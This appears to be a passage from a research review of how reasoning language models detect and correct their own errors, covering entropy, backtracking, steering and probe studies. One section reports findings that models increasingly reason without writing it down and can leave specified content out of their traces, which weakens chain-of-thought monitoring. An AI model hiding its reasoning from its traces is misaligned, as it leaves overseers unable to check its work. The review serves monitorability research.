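Having a diagnosis lowered repetition by about four or five points, but the differences between the four conditions weren't statistically significant. The explanations produced the largest overall gain in valid questions, but their advantage wasn't significant in six of the eight models. Plain retries did about as well as the instructions and keywords.

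One of o4-mini's attempts shows how a diagnosis can fail. The model was looking for existing trick questions that weren't part of the test. It chose a riddle about lily pads that double in number every day and wrote, incorrectly, that the riddle was widely shared but not in the test. On its second attempt, it submitted the same riddle with the same justification. It could state the rule but was wrong about whether the riddle broke it.

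The category labels need some caution too, because human reviewers agreed with the model judges only moderately (a kappa of 0.54). The judges also showed each model which questions had failed, so the study tests how a model uses a diagnosis, not whether it can detect a failure by itself.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) compared how readily models criticize their own reasoning with how good their judgments are. Six models read three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and had to match them to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. In most conditions, the model learned the true ages after each attempt and had to explain its choices.

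DeepSeek V4's explanations were the most self-critical. The word "stereotype" or a closely related word appeared in 68 of its 114 explanations, and in the passages that Lee read, it referred to the model's own reasoning. But when the models saw the answers without any added context, DeepSeek V4 had the highest average confidence, 88 percent, and the lowest accuracy, 23 percent, which is below the one-third expected from guessing.

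A model that makes more mistakes has more errors to criticize, so its self-criticism should partly reflect its low accuracy. The other two weak models are therefore a better comparison. GPT-4o scored 25 percent and mentioned stereotypes in only 2 of 114 explanations, while Grok 4.5 scored 35 percent and mentioned them in only 5 of 113. The amount of self-criticism varied far more than accuracy did, so it is a poor guide to how well a model judges.

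Every session started afresh, so DeepSeek V4 had no access to its earlier explanations, and these results don't show that it failed to learn from its diagnosis. Lee suggests testing that by repeating the matching task in the same session, after the explanation. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of how well these models judge age in general, because the test used only three pieces of writing, one of them chosen to defy expectations.

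### When the mistake is never written down

Each of the four cases requires either a written mistake or written working without one. Newer models can do much more of their reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people follow what AI systems are doing are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

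According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

The trend may well continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links models' better reasoning without writing it down to improvements in pre-training and to some changes in model design, both of which developers pursue for other reasons.

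Suppose a model computes 17 × 4 as 58 internally, corrects it to 68, and writes only "408 − 39 = 369". A reader would see correct work with no revision. The correction wouldn't appear in the wrong-to-right rate, and nobody could count it as a silent correction, because there would be no written mistake to compare with the answer. Phan and colleagues could count silent corrections only because the error was in the text. Experimenters also can't plant an error in unwritten working by editing a trace.

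A model's diagnosis of its own mistake is harder to check when the model does some of its reasoning without writing it out. If it writes "I forgot to carry the 1" about a calculation it never wrote out, no line in the trace can confirm or refute that. The written revisions would also be a biased sample, probably weighted towards problems too long or too hard for the model to finish without writing.

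The 40-minute figure measures what GPT-6 Astra can do without writing any working, not how much reasoning it leaves out when it is free to write. But school problems like the one about the ducks take a student far less than 40 minutes, so the newest models could probably make and fix a mistake while solving one without leaving any trace of it.

Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when AISI told them to, though they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI reports that reward training and training on text written by other models can both increase this control. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, and it has no figures for how often models omit things in normal use. Still, the better a model is at leaving things out,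 the less we can conclude from a trace that mentions no mistake.

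## Whether backtracking responds to uncertainty or to error

A model might backtrack because it has made a mistake or because it is uncertain how to continue, and difficult steps can cause both. Most researchers who study whether uncertainty causes backtracking measure *token entropy*, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

### Measuring uncertainty

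The formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token and ln is the natural logarithm. Take two points in the pencil problem, with invented probabilities. After "17 × 4 =", the model gives 97 percent to 68 and 1 percent to each of three other numbers. At the start of the next sentence, it gives 25 percent each to "So", "Now", "Then" and "Wait".

Peaked: H = −(0.97 ln 0.97 + 3 × 0.01 ln 0.01) = 0.17

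Flat: H = −(4 × 0.25 ln 0.25) = 1.39

Raising e to the power of H gives the effective number of options, which is about 1.2 in the first case and exactly 4 in the second.

Most tokens in real traces are like the first case. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth were above 0.672.

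Entropy doesn't show what the model is unsure about. It could be any of these:

- The wording, such as "So there are 408 pencils" or "That makes 408 pencils".
- The next step, such as whether to subtract the 39 or check the multiplication first.
- The last step, such as whether 17 × 4 really is 68.

Only the last of these is doubt about an error, and it probably accounts for a small part of the total. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that most tokens that set a solution's plan have high entropy, but that fewer than 10 percent of high-entropy tokens set the plan. Many of the others reflect different ways to phrase the same thing.

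A model can detect an error without a rise in entropy. If it detected a mistake with high confidence, it might give "Wait" a probability of 97 percent, and the entropy would be only 0.17. High entropy at the word "wait" means that the model could easily have written something else.

### The case for uncertainty

According to the uncertainty hypothesis, models backtrack when several continuations are about equally likely, whether or not they have made a mistake.

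The simplest evidence is that Wang and colleagues found "wait", "however" and "suppose" among the tokens with the highest average entropy, while word endings and pieces of formulas had the lowest. Making the model's token choices less random at high-entropy points also lowered AIME scores more than doing so everywhere else, so these points seem to affect which path the model takes.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, examined high-entropy stretches of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on MATH-500, where the most common words included "maybe", "perhaps", "wait" and "check". When they cut each trace at the last high-entropy point and had the model answer, it used 26.8 percent fewer reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell only from 92.8 to 92.6 percent, so the reasoning after that point had, on balance, corrected almost no errors.

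This evidence is only correlational, and uncertainty alone can't be enough to cause backtracking. *Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) reports high entropy at similar turning points, marked by words like "Given" and "Since", in three older models not specially trained for long reasoning. But models of that kind rarely stop to check their work.

*Activation steering* gives more direct evidence about what causes backtracking. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. Researchers average these numbers over places where the model is about to backtrack, then subtract the average over all places. The difference is called a *direction*. They add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. If the model backtracks more, the direction can influence backtracking and isn't just a by-product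 of it.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) had R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the base model it came from, Llama-3.1-8B, process the same traces, and computed a direction from each model's activations. The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as effectively as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represented something relevant, and that training on reasoning traces connected it to backtracking.

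They measured backtracking as the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", so the direction might simply have made those words more likely. They checked whether it directly raised the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but", and found no significant increase. Directions from later layers did raise these scores, but they were worse at inducing backtracking. Directions for other parts of reasoning, such as setting up the problem, also had much less effect. But random noise did make the reasoning model write "wait" more often, and the text still made sense.

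What the direction represents is unknown. It predicted backtracking poorly in ordinary traces, where it was often present when the model didn't backtrack and sometimes absent when the model did. Ward and colleagues suggest it is one of several triggers. It worked best when they computed it from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Activations at that point can't reflect a mistake the model makes later in the sentence, although they could reflect an earlier one.

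Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found many influences on whether the same reasoning model writes "wait". They decomposed its activations into 32,768 recurring patterns, called features, and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it. They studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

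To see what these features do, the researchers steered the model on a problem asking for three primes that add up to 100. The model had already found a correct answer, 2, 19 and 79, and had then written "Wait" to check for other combinations. Depending on the feature, steering made the model return to its first approach, drift into unrelated facts, repeat that it didn't know, or finish its answer, so "wait" does not come from a single warning signal.

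Troitskii and colleagues also steered four of the features on 100 MATH-500 problems. For three of them, accuracy stayed between 79 and 84 percent, close to the 81 percent without steering. The fourth, which promotes "wait", lowered accuracy to 61 percent and made the typical response 45 percent longer. More hesitation didn't lead to more correction here, although steering this strongly can also damage a model's reasoning in other ways.

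Both studies show that internal states cause backtracking, but not that those states represent uncertainty. Neither study compared the states after correct steps with those after incorrect steps, so they also don't show whether the states represent error.

### Evidence against a simple link

If uncertainty drove backtracking, we would expect more changes of course in traces with higher entropy. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro tested this on the traces from their small Qwen model, in effect comparing attempts at the same problem. When a trace's average entropy was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a change of course were 2.05 times as high in crosswords and 1.19 times as high in Rush Hour. In mathematics they were only 0.58 times as high, which would lower the share of traces with a change of course from 2.6 to about 1.6 percent. With all three kinds of problem pooled, the odds were 0.77 times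 as high, but the margin of error included no relationship.

They suggest that mathematics traces with high entropy often contain aimless exploration rather than a clear change of strategy. But they averaged entropy over the whole trace, so this is a weak test of the claim that *local* uncertainty triggers a shift. A trace could have low entropy almost everywhere, with one sharp spike just before a shift, and still have a low average.

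The timing of "wait" is a bigger problem for the uncertainty hypothesis. By stopping models partway and asking for their answers, *Oops, Wait* found that "wait" often comes after the probability of the right answer has already jumped. Uncertainty about the answer can't explain most of these uses. The model might still be unsure whether to stop or check again, but that kind of uncertainty needn't be related to an error.

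Some uses of "wait" may just be habit. The same paper compared R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, trained on about 1,000. Before the jump, s1.1-32B wrote "wait" about 1.5 times as often, but its "wait" was only about a quarter as likely to be followed by a large rise in the probability of the right answer. It seems to have learned to write the word without fully learning when to use it.

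Words of hesitation do predict wrong answers, but mostly because they are more common in long responses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500. The count separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.807, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After an adjustment for length, this fell to 0.474. (The adjustment may remove too much, because a model that notices a mistake and works on it will also write more.)

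### Confident mistakes and needless doubt

Even if uncertainty did drive backtracking, backtracking would track errors only to the extent that the model's confidence was *calibrated*, meaning that steps assigned 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Its confidence would also have to vary from step to step. A model that assigned 90 percent confidence to every step could be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't indicate which steps to recheck.

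Suppose a model writes 1,000 steps, gets 100 of them wrong, and backtracks after every step it is unsure about (the numbers are invented):

| | Unsure, backtracks | Confident, carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Right step | 140 | 760 | 900 |

The hit rate is 60 percent and the false-alarm rate is 15.6 percent, so d′ is about 1.27. The model gets this score without checking any step for errors. It does not backtrack after the 40 confident mistakes, and 70 percent of its backtracking follows steps that were hard but correct.

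Now give the same model problems with more traps, where its mistakes feel as natural to it as its correct steps:

| | Unsure, backtracks | Confident, carries on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Right step | 180 | 720 | 900 |

The model makes the same number of mistakes and backtracks just as often, but it now backtracks 20 percent of the time whether or not it has made a mistake, so d′ is zero. It would look just as careful to someone reading its traces.

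Confident mistakes are common in practice, and they tend to come back. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, took right and wrong responses to the same problems from two Qwen3 base models. In each response they found a 32-token stretch of low entropy and one of high entropy, then had the model continue 64 times from just before each. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

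| Original response | From a confident stretch | From an uncertain stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, wrong | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, wrong | 3.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, right | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, right | 62.5% | 41.8% |

When the response was wrong, restarting from an uncertain point worked much better than restarting from a confident one. When the response was right, restarting from the uncertain point worked worse, and most of those new attempts failed. A model can therefore use uncertainty to choose where to restart, but not to decide whether to restart at all. The study used only 20 moderately difficult problems per model, so the exact percentages may be imprecise.

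Reasoning at length may make confident mistakes a bigger problem. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer mistakes, but in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance that two wrong answers matched rose from 38 to 51 percent.

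A model's confidence may also become less reliable as a solution goes on. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence, judged from token probabilities, and accuracy. The gap, which would be 0 with perfect calibration, grew from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

### Is calibrated uncertainty enough?

A defender of these models could reply that a model whose uncertainty tracks its errors is sensitive to those errors. We call a smoke alarm a fire alarm, even though it detects smoke, because smoke and fire usually occur together.

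Good evidence suggests that uncertainty and error often go together here too. According to *REWIND* (2026), average token entropy separated right from wrong responses to MATH-500 problems with an AUROC of 0.746. On questions with both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher average entropy 88 percent of the time, so question difficulty alone doesn't explain the link. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) found higher entropy at the points where models made key errors in long chains of simple steps.

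The strength of the link depends heavily on the kind of uncertainty and how researchers measure it. In Althoubi's data, the AUROC of answer-token entropy for a single model ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks. Entropy over eight separately sampled answers was much more dependable, with average AUROCs of 0.828 to 0.879. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* also sampled answers, but at each step of a solution, and found that solutions in which the entropy of those answers fell at every step were 21.9 points more accurate than the rest. However, *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), an attempt to reproduce that result, reports that choices such as how to divide a solution into steps change what is measured.

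I think the reply is right but incomplete. A model that backtracks when it is unsure, and is unsure mostly when it is wrong, does have a d′ above zero. But it will fail to backtrack on errors it is confident about, so it matters whether it responds to uncertainty or to error.

Uncertainty can produce results that look like error correction. When a model gives two answers similar probabilities, they will often be the right answer and the most plausible wrong one, and a small change in probability could then reverse their order. This could also explain the reversals in Huginn that Cui and Ye describe as directed error correction.

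### An experiment that would separate them

Entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities before it writes a token, so it is the same whichever token comes next. Suppose that after "17 × 4 =", a model gives 68 a probability of 70 percent and 58 a probability of 30 percent. The entropy is 0.61 nats whether the model then writes 68 or 58. If only this uncertainty mattered, the model would backtrack equally often after both.

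If it backtracks more after 58, it is responding to something about what it wrote. That could be the error, or it could be the fact that 58 was the less likely number. To separate these, we also need cases where the model favors the wrong answer, with 58 at 70 percent and 68 at 30 percent. The three explanations then predict different patterns:

| What the model writes | If uncertainty triggers backtracking | If unlikely text does | If error does |
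|---|---|---|---|
| 68, at 70% (right, likely) | Same in every row | Less | Less |
| 58, at 30% (wrong, unlikely) | Same in every row | More | More |
| 68, at 30% (right, unlikely) | Same in every row | More | Less |
| 58, at 70% (wrong, likely) | Same in every row | Less | More |

Researchers would have to measure the entropy before the step rather than at the "wait" that follows. A model that detects an error may become uncertain how to continue, so controlling for that later uncertainty could hide the effect they are looking for.

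The planted-error test by Kou and colleagues comes closest to this design. The model's uncertainty before the planted error was the same in both versions of a solution, so it can't explain why OLMo-3 wrote "wait" much more often after the error than after the correct step. Reward training strengthened this response, raising d′ from 0.77 to about 1.3. Before that training, "wait" followed 47.1 percent of the errors and 19.9 percent of the correct steps.

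But planted errors are mostly things the model was unlikely to write, so this test mainly compares the first two rows of the table, where both explanations predict the same result. The last two rows would distinguish them. The fourth will be the hardest for any model, because recalculating will usually give 58 again. A model that rarely backtracks there may still be sensitive to errors that it can expose by recalculating, so the third row is also needed. If the model backtracks as often after an unlikely but correct 68 as after an unlikely and wrong 58, it is responding to how unlikely the number is rather than to the error.

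## What internal states register about errors

A model that carries on after a mistake may have no internal sign of the error, or its activations may differ after the mistake without affecting what it writes next. Researchers look for such differences with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

### Predicting whether an answer is right

A common kind of probe calculates

p(wrong) = σ(w·h + b)

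where h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ turns the total into a probability. Researchers mark many of the model's answers right or wrong with an answer key, find the weights that best predict those marks, and test the probe on new questions. The usual score is the AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. The model never sees the probe's output.

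Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, applied probes to the candidate answers in reasoning traces from five R1-Distill models and QwQ-32B, using three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. They cut each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", had Gemini 2.0 Flash find and grade the answer in each piece, and trained a probe on the activations at the end of each piece.

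The paper reports probe AUROCs above 0.7 throughout, although one of its tables gives 0.67 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the logic puzzles. The best result, above 0.9, was for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME, in a test with only 25 problems. Probes transferred well between similar subjects but poorly between different ones. For the Llama model, a probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH but 0.56 on the logic puzzles.

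They then used a probe to stop the same Llama model once the predicted probability that an answer was correct reached a set threshold. On MATH, the model was 88.6 percent accurate without early stopping. A threshold of 0.9 reduced token use by 19 percent with no loss of accuracy, and a threshold of 0.85 reduced it by 24 percent with 88.2 percent accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5 percent accuracy, compared with 87.4 percent for the probe at a similar length.

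Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether their answers are right but don't fully use this information. The experiment supports this for cases where models needlessly check right answers, but it doesn't show that models kept wrong answers despite encoding that they were wrong.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

The main pitfall is that a probe may recognize hard questions rather than wrong answers. Take the earlier example of 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, which a model solves 90 and 30 percent of the time. Suppose it answers each question once, and a probe detects only whether the question is hard:

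| | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 70 |

In 66 percent of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In another 31 percent, both questions are equally hard, so the probe's ranking is no better than chance. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.81, although it has no information about the answers themselves.

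Real data show the same effect. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, scored each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This score uses nothing from the attempt itself, but its AUROC was 0.873.

Bulut also rebuilt an earlier probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens of a trace. It scored 0.849 across problems but 0.496, no better than guessing, when Bulut compared attempts at the same problem. That comparison used 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts. A new probe, trained after removing each problem's average activations, reached only 0.556 after 32 tokens.

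Zhang and colleagues did not control for difficulty in this way. Bulut predicts that doing so would shrink their results substantially, but hasn't tested this. But Zhang and colleagues probed finished candidate answers, where there is more to detect than after four tokens, and some of their traces contain both right and wrong answers to the same problem. Even so, a probe that detected only whether a problem was easy would also have saved tokens, by stopping the model at its first answer to easy problems.

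A probe can pick up more than difficulty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats a classifier given features of the prompt, such as its length and keywords. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes another check, which is to shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. If the probe still does well, it is probably memorizing cues.

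A probe may also detect whether a step fits the text before it, which usually but not always means the step is correct. *PAIR* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states got worse when the earlier text contained errors, while probes on attention patterns, which record how much a model draws on each earlier token, held up better. The decline in hidden-state probes is a serious concern for monitoring, which needs to work when the model has made a mistake several lines earlier.

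### Does the text hide the error?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) claim in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in them. A probe of Qwen2.5-3B's internal states at the end of its traces predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether the final answer was right, while a classifier that read the text scored only 0.59. When asked how confident it was, the model averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones.

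The comparison between 0.95 and 0.59 is unfair because the text classifier was given only the first step of each trace, where the probe scored 0.79. The 0.95 was also the best of five held-out results, and the other four ranged from 0.72 to 0.85. The 0.85 came from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study. In another table, which uses fewer problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scores only 0.80 on full traces.

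There may also be a problem with the traces. The paper reports an accuracy of 33 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, well below the 53 percent for the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B. This could be because many of the larger model's traces were cut off before the answer. If so, a probe at the last token could do well by recognizing unfinished text.

Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. For three of the four ordinary models, wrong traces received higher error scores by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that is an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.7, which is better than chance but far from 0.95. For the fourth model, the difference was only 0.13. For the reasoning model, right traces received higher error scores than wrong ones. This difference was not statistically significant, but only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces.

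*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, often stated more than 85 percent confidence in wrong answers, and became more overconfident when they reasoned for longer. A model's stated confidence can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy, even if its activations contain better information.

Whether that information is hidden depends on how good the text classifier is. Yuan and colleagues used one that mostly counts words. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested stronger classifiers on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that, like Huginn, passes its internal state through the same layers several times. The questions were logic puzzles, each with the answer "true", "false" or "unknown". The probe used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, from attempts that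 had not stated an answer by that point.

On a first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens. On a second set, Kirin gave the comparison classifier some facts about each question, such as the length of the proof it required, and the difference disappeared:

| Second set of puzzles | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
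| Probe on activations | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

Kirin then paired a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question. In 74 percent of 73 pairs, the probe gave the right answer the higher score, so its score reflected more than the question's difficulty. But at least for these puzzles, the information was in the text, since a word-counting classifier scored 75 percent and a fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens scored 72 percent.

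The probe's accuracy also depended on timing. It ranked 76 percent of pairs correctly when the wrong attempt was going to state its answer earlier than the right one, and 52 percent of the remaining pairs. It may therefore have detected that the model was about to answer too soon, which is a useful warning sign, rather than a particular mistake. The result didn't clearly carry over to school mathematics (53 percent of 253 pairs) or to a sister model (57 percent of 102).

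### Attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues tried four ways to improve answers using what their probe had found. They removed the "error direction" from the activations while the model wrote, used the probe to choose among several attempts, prompted the model to try again, and inserted activations from correct traces into new attempts. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it can reveal errors but can't fix them.

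The results for choosing and retrying suggest a different problem. The table shows the percentage of right answers:

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 60 | 70 |
| Retry every answer | 57 | 67 |
| Retry only wrong answers, using the answer key | 61 | 71 |
| Choose at random from 12 attempts | 56 | 72 |
| Let the probe choose from 12 attempts | 62 | 70 |
| Majority vote among 12 attempts | 75 | 75 |
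| At least one of 12 attempts is right | 88 | 91 |

Using the answer key, a perfect error detector, to decide when to retry gained only one point. These models mostly failed to fix their answers even when they retried at the right time, so the retry test is weak evidence of how well the error signal detected errors.

Choosing among 12 attempts at the same problem is a better test of the signal, because the probe can't benefit from recognizing which problems are hard. The probe did not do much better than a random choice. This result fits with the modest differences between attempts at the same problem and suggests that much of the 0.95 came from differences between problems.

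Removing the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 points, depending on the model and the strength. Inserting activations from correct traces did much more damage. With an even blend of old and new activations, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65 percent to zero. This probably shows that the mixture disrupted the model, since activations from one text needn't fit another. It doesn't show that the model ignores its own error signal. (In one version of the test, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent, but those percentages match a sample of 15 problems, so the gain was probably two.)

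*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports more success with a different direction, which Phan and colleagues found in runs that recovered from planted errors. Adding this direction to the activations made models 4 to 5 points better at finding the wrong step in solutions generated by other language models. On GSM8K, adding it also raised Qwen3-4B's rate of recovery from planted errors from 77 to nearly 90 percent, and subtracting it lowered the rate to just above 50 percent.

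Some of this may reflect a stricter criterion for accepting solutions, because the added direction also made Qwen3-4B reject more correct ones. The effects on ordinary problems were smaller and less consistent. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 93.0 to 92.8 percent, while the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill's rose from 94.2 to 95.6 percent. Still, these results show that some internal states can influence error correction, so the failures that Yuan and colleagues report don't generalize to every error-related signal.

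A signal also has to appear at the right place to trigger a useful revision. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They had the models continue their own wrong traces many times from different points. In some traces, the model had a reasonable chance of success until one step, after which almost every continuation failed.

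A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct scored 0.81 for both models, only slightly above the 0.77 and 0.78 of a classifier using features of the text. The probe did worst on traces spoiled by a single step, where revision might have helped most. For the larger model, it rated 81 percent of these traces as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47 percent of wrong traces from which the model could still have recovered at any point. No individual probe located the fatal step better than a rule based only on the trace's length.

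The information may still be present despite these misses. Another probe, trained differently on the same activations, gave the spoiled traces lower scores than the recoverable ones. In the larger model, predicted correctness also dipped at the fatal step. But the evidence that reasoning models register *where* they go wrong is much weaker than the evidence that their activations predict whether the final answer will be right.

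### Choosing an answer and evaluating it

The clearest evidence that a model uses an internal error signal comes from an experiment with trivia questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) gave 7,227 questions from the TriviaQA dataset to Gemma 3 27B. The model answered each question and stated its confidence. It then received a separate prompt containing the question and its answer, judged whether the answer was correct, and gave a second answer.

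These were its verdicts:

| | Verdict "correct" | Verdict "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98% | 2% |
| Wrong answers | 68% | 32% |

Kumaran and colleagues count "correct" verdicts as the signal, which gives a hit rate of 98 percent and a false-alarm rate of 68 percent. Counting errors as the signal, as the rest of these comparisons do, gives a hit rate of 32 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. Sensitivity (d′) is 1.67 either way, but the criterion changes from −1.34 to +1.34 because a model that tends to accept answers rarely flags errors.

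Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answer to 79.2 percent on the second. This gain and the published test statistic together imply that the model corrected about 310 wrong answers, or about 17.5 percent of them, and made about 40 right answers wrong, or less than 1 percent of them. At this starting accuracy, the model needed to correct wrong answers at only about three times the rate at which it made right ones wrong to keep its accuracy from falling.

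The model always chose the most probable next token, so repeating the same prompt would have produced the same answer. The gain therefore can't come from random variation between attempts. But the second prompt was different from the first, and a different prompt can change the answer even if the model doesn't judge its earlier one.

Kumaran and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing the signal that chooses an answer from one that evaluates it afterwards. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, gives Sydney a probability of 60 percent and Canberra 40 percent, and answers "Sydney". It can't detect the error from those probabilities, because they favor Sydney. It needs a separate evaluation, such as checking how well the finished answer fits the question. People can similarly fail to recall a name but recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

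(The argument is strictly true only for one-token answers. With longer ones, the model can choose a likely first token and end up with an answer that is less probable overall than one it passed over.)

To look for a separate evaluation, the researchers examined the model's activations at the line break just after the answer. These activations could not reflect the instruction to verify the answer, because that instruction came later in the text. A probe on them predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.908 for the best combination of stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was right. For wrong answers alone, the figures were 0.958 and 0.715.

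This probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right, so its high score doesn't mean the model could detect nearly all its errors. Stated confidence predicted the verdict better than token probabilities did, which supports the idea of a separate evaluation. But confidence and the verdict are both reports by the model about the same answer, so some agreement is unsurprising. Token probabilities predicted whether the answer was right slightly better than stated confidence did (0.76 versus 0.74).

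The activations after the answer also contained a little information about which errors the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.614 in predicting which changes would succeed. Stated confidence and the strength of the verdict predicted this no better than chance. The probe did better on Qwen 2.5 7B, with an AUROC of 0.774.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the activations influence the verdict, which most studies that use probes don't do. On a sample of 1,000 questions, scrambling the answer in the second prompt lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, raised it to 0.89. Removing only the activations at the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. The model can therefore use the information stored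 at the line break but doesn't depend on it.

In this experiment, the model produced no reasoning trace and gave its verdict because a prompt asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use the same kind of signal to trigger backtracking in the middle of a trace, but the experiment didn't test this hypothesis. It would fit with Ward and colleagues' finding that training on reasoning traces connected an existing internal direction to backtracking, but nobody has shown that the two signals are the same.

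### When information goes unused

A model may have the knowledge to reject an answer without applying it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three non-reasoning models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City", to which one wrong answer was Hillary Clinton. They kept only the wrong answers that each model could recognize as wrong when asked about the facts separately, such as where Clinton was born. When allowed to continue writing after their answers, the models took back between 1.5 and 26 percent of these errors, depending on the model and the type of question.

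Yang and Jia found evidence that the models had not detected the errors they failed to take back. They trained a probe on true and false answers to other questions. It could barely distinguish the models' right answers from their wrong ones, but it predicted fairly well which answers a model would take back. For most of the errors a model did not take back, its activations right after the answer resembled those after a correct answer. The relevant fact was stored in the model but had not affected its evaluation of what it had just written.

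The models took back more than 70 percent of their answers when Yang and Jia pushed these activations towards "false", and almost none when they pushed them towards "true". Pushing towards "false" made the models take back right answers as well as wrong ones, so it mainly lowered the criterion for taking back an answer. Fine-tuning did better, because it taught the models to take back wrong answers and keep right ones. It also made the probe's scores agree more closely with the facts.

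A model can therefore fail to use information in two ways. It may store a relevant fact but still evaluate its wrong answer as correct, or its evaluation may be right without changing what it writes. Yang and Jia's results fit the first description. Yuan and colleagues argue for the second, but their probe may have detected difficulty or features of the text rather than the model's evaluation.

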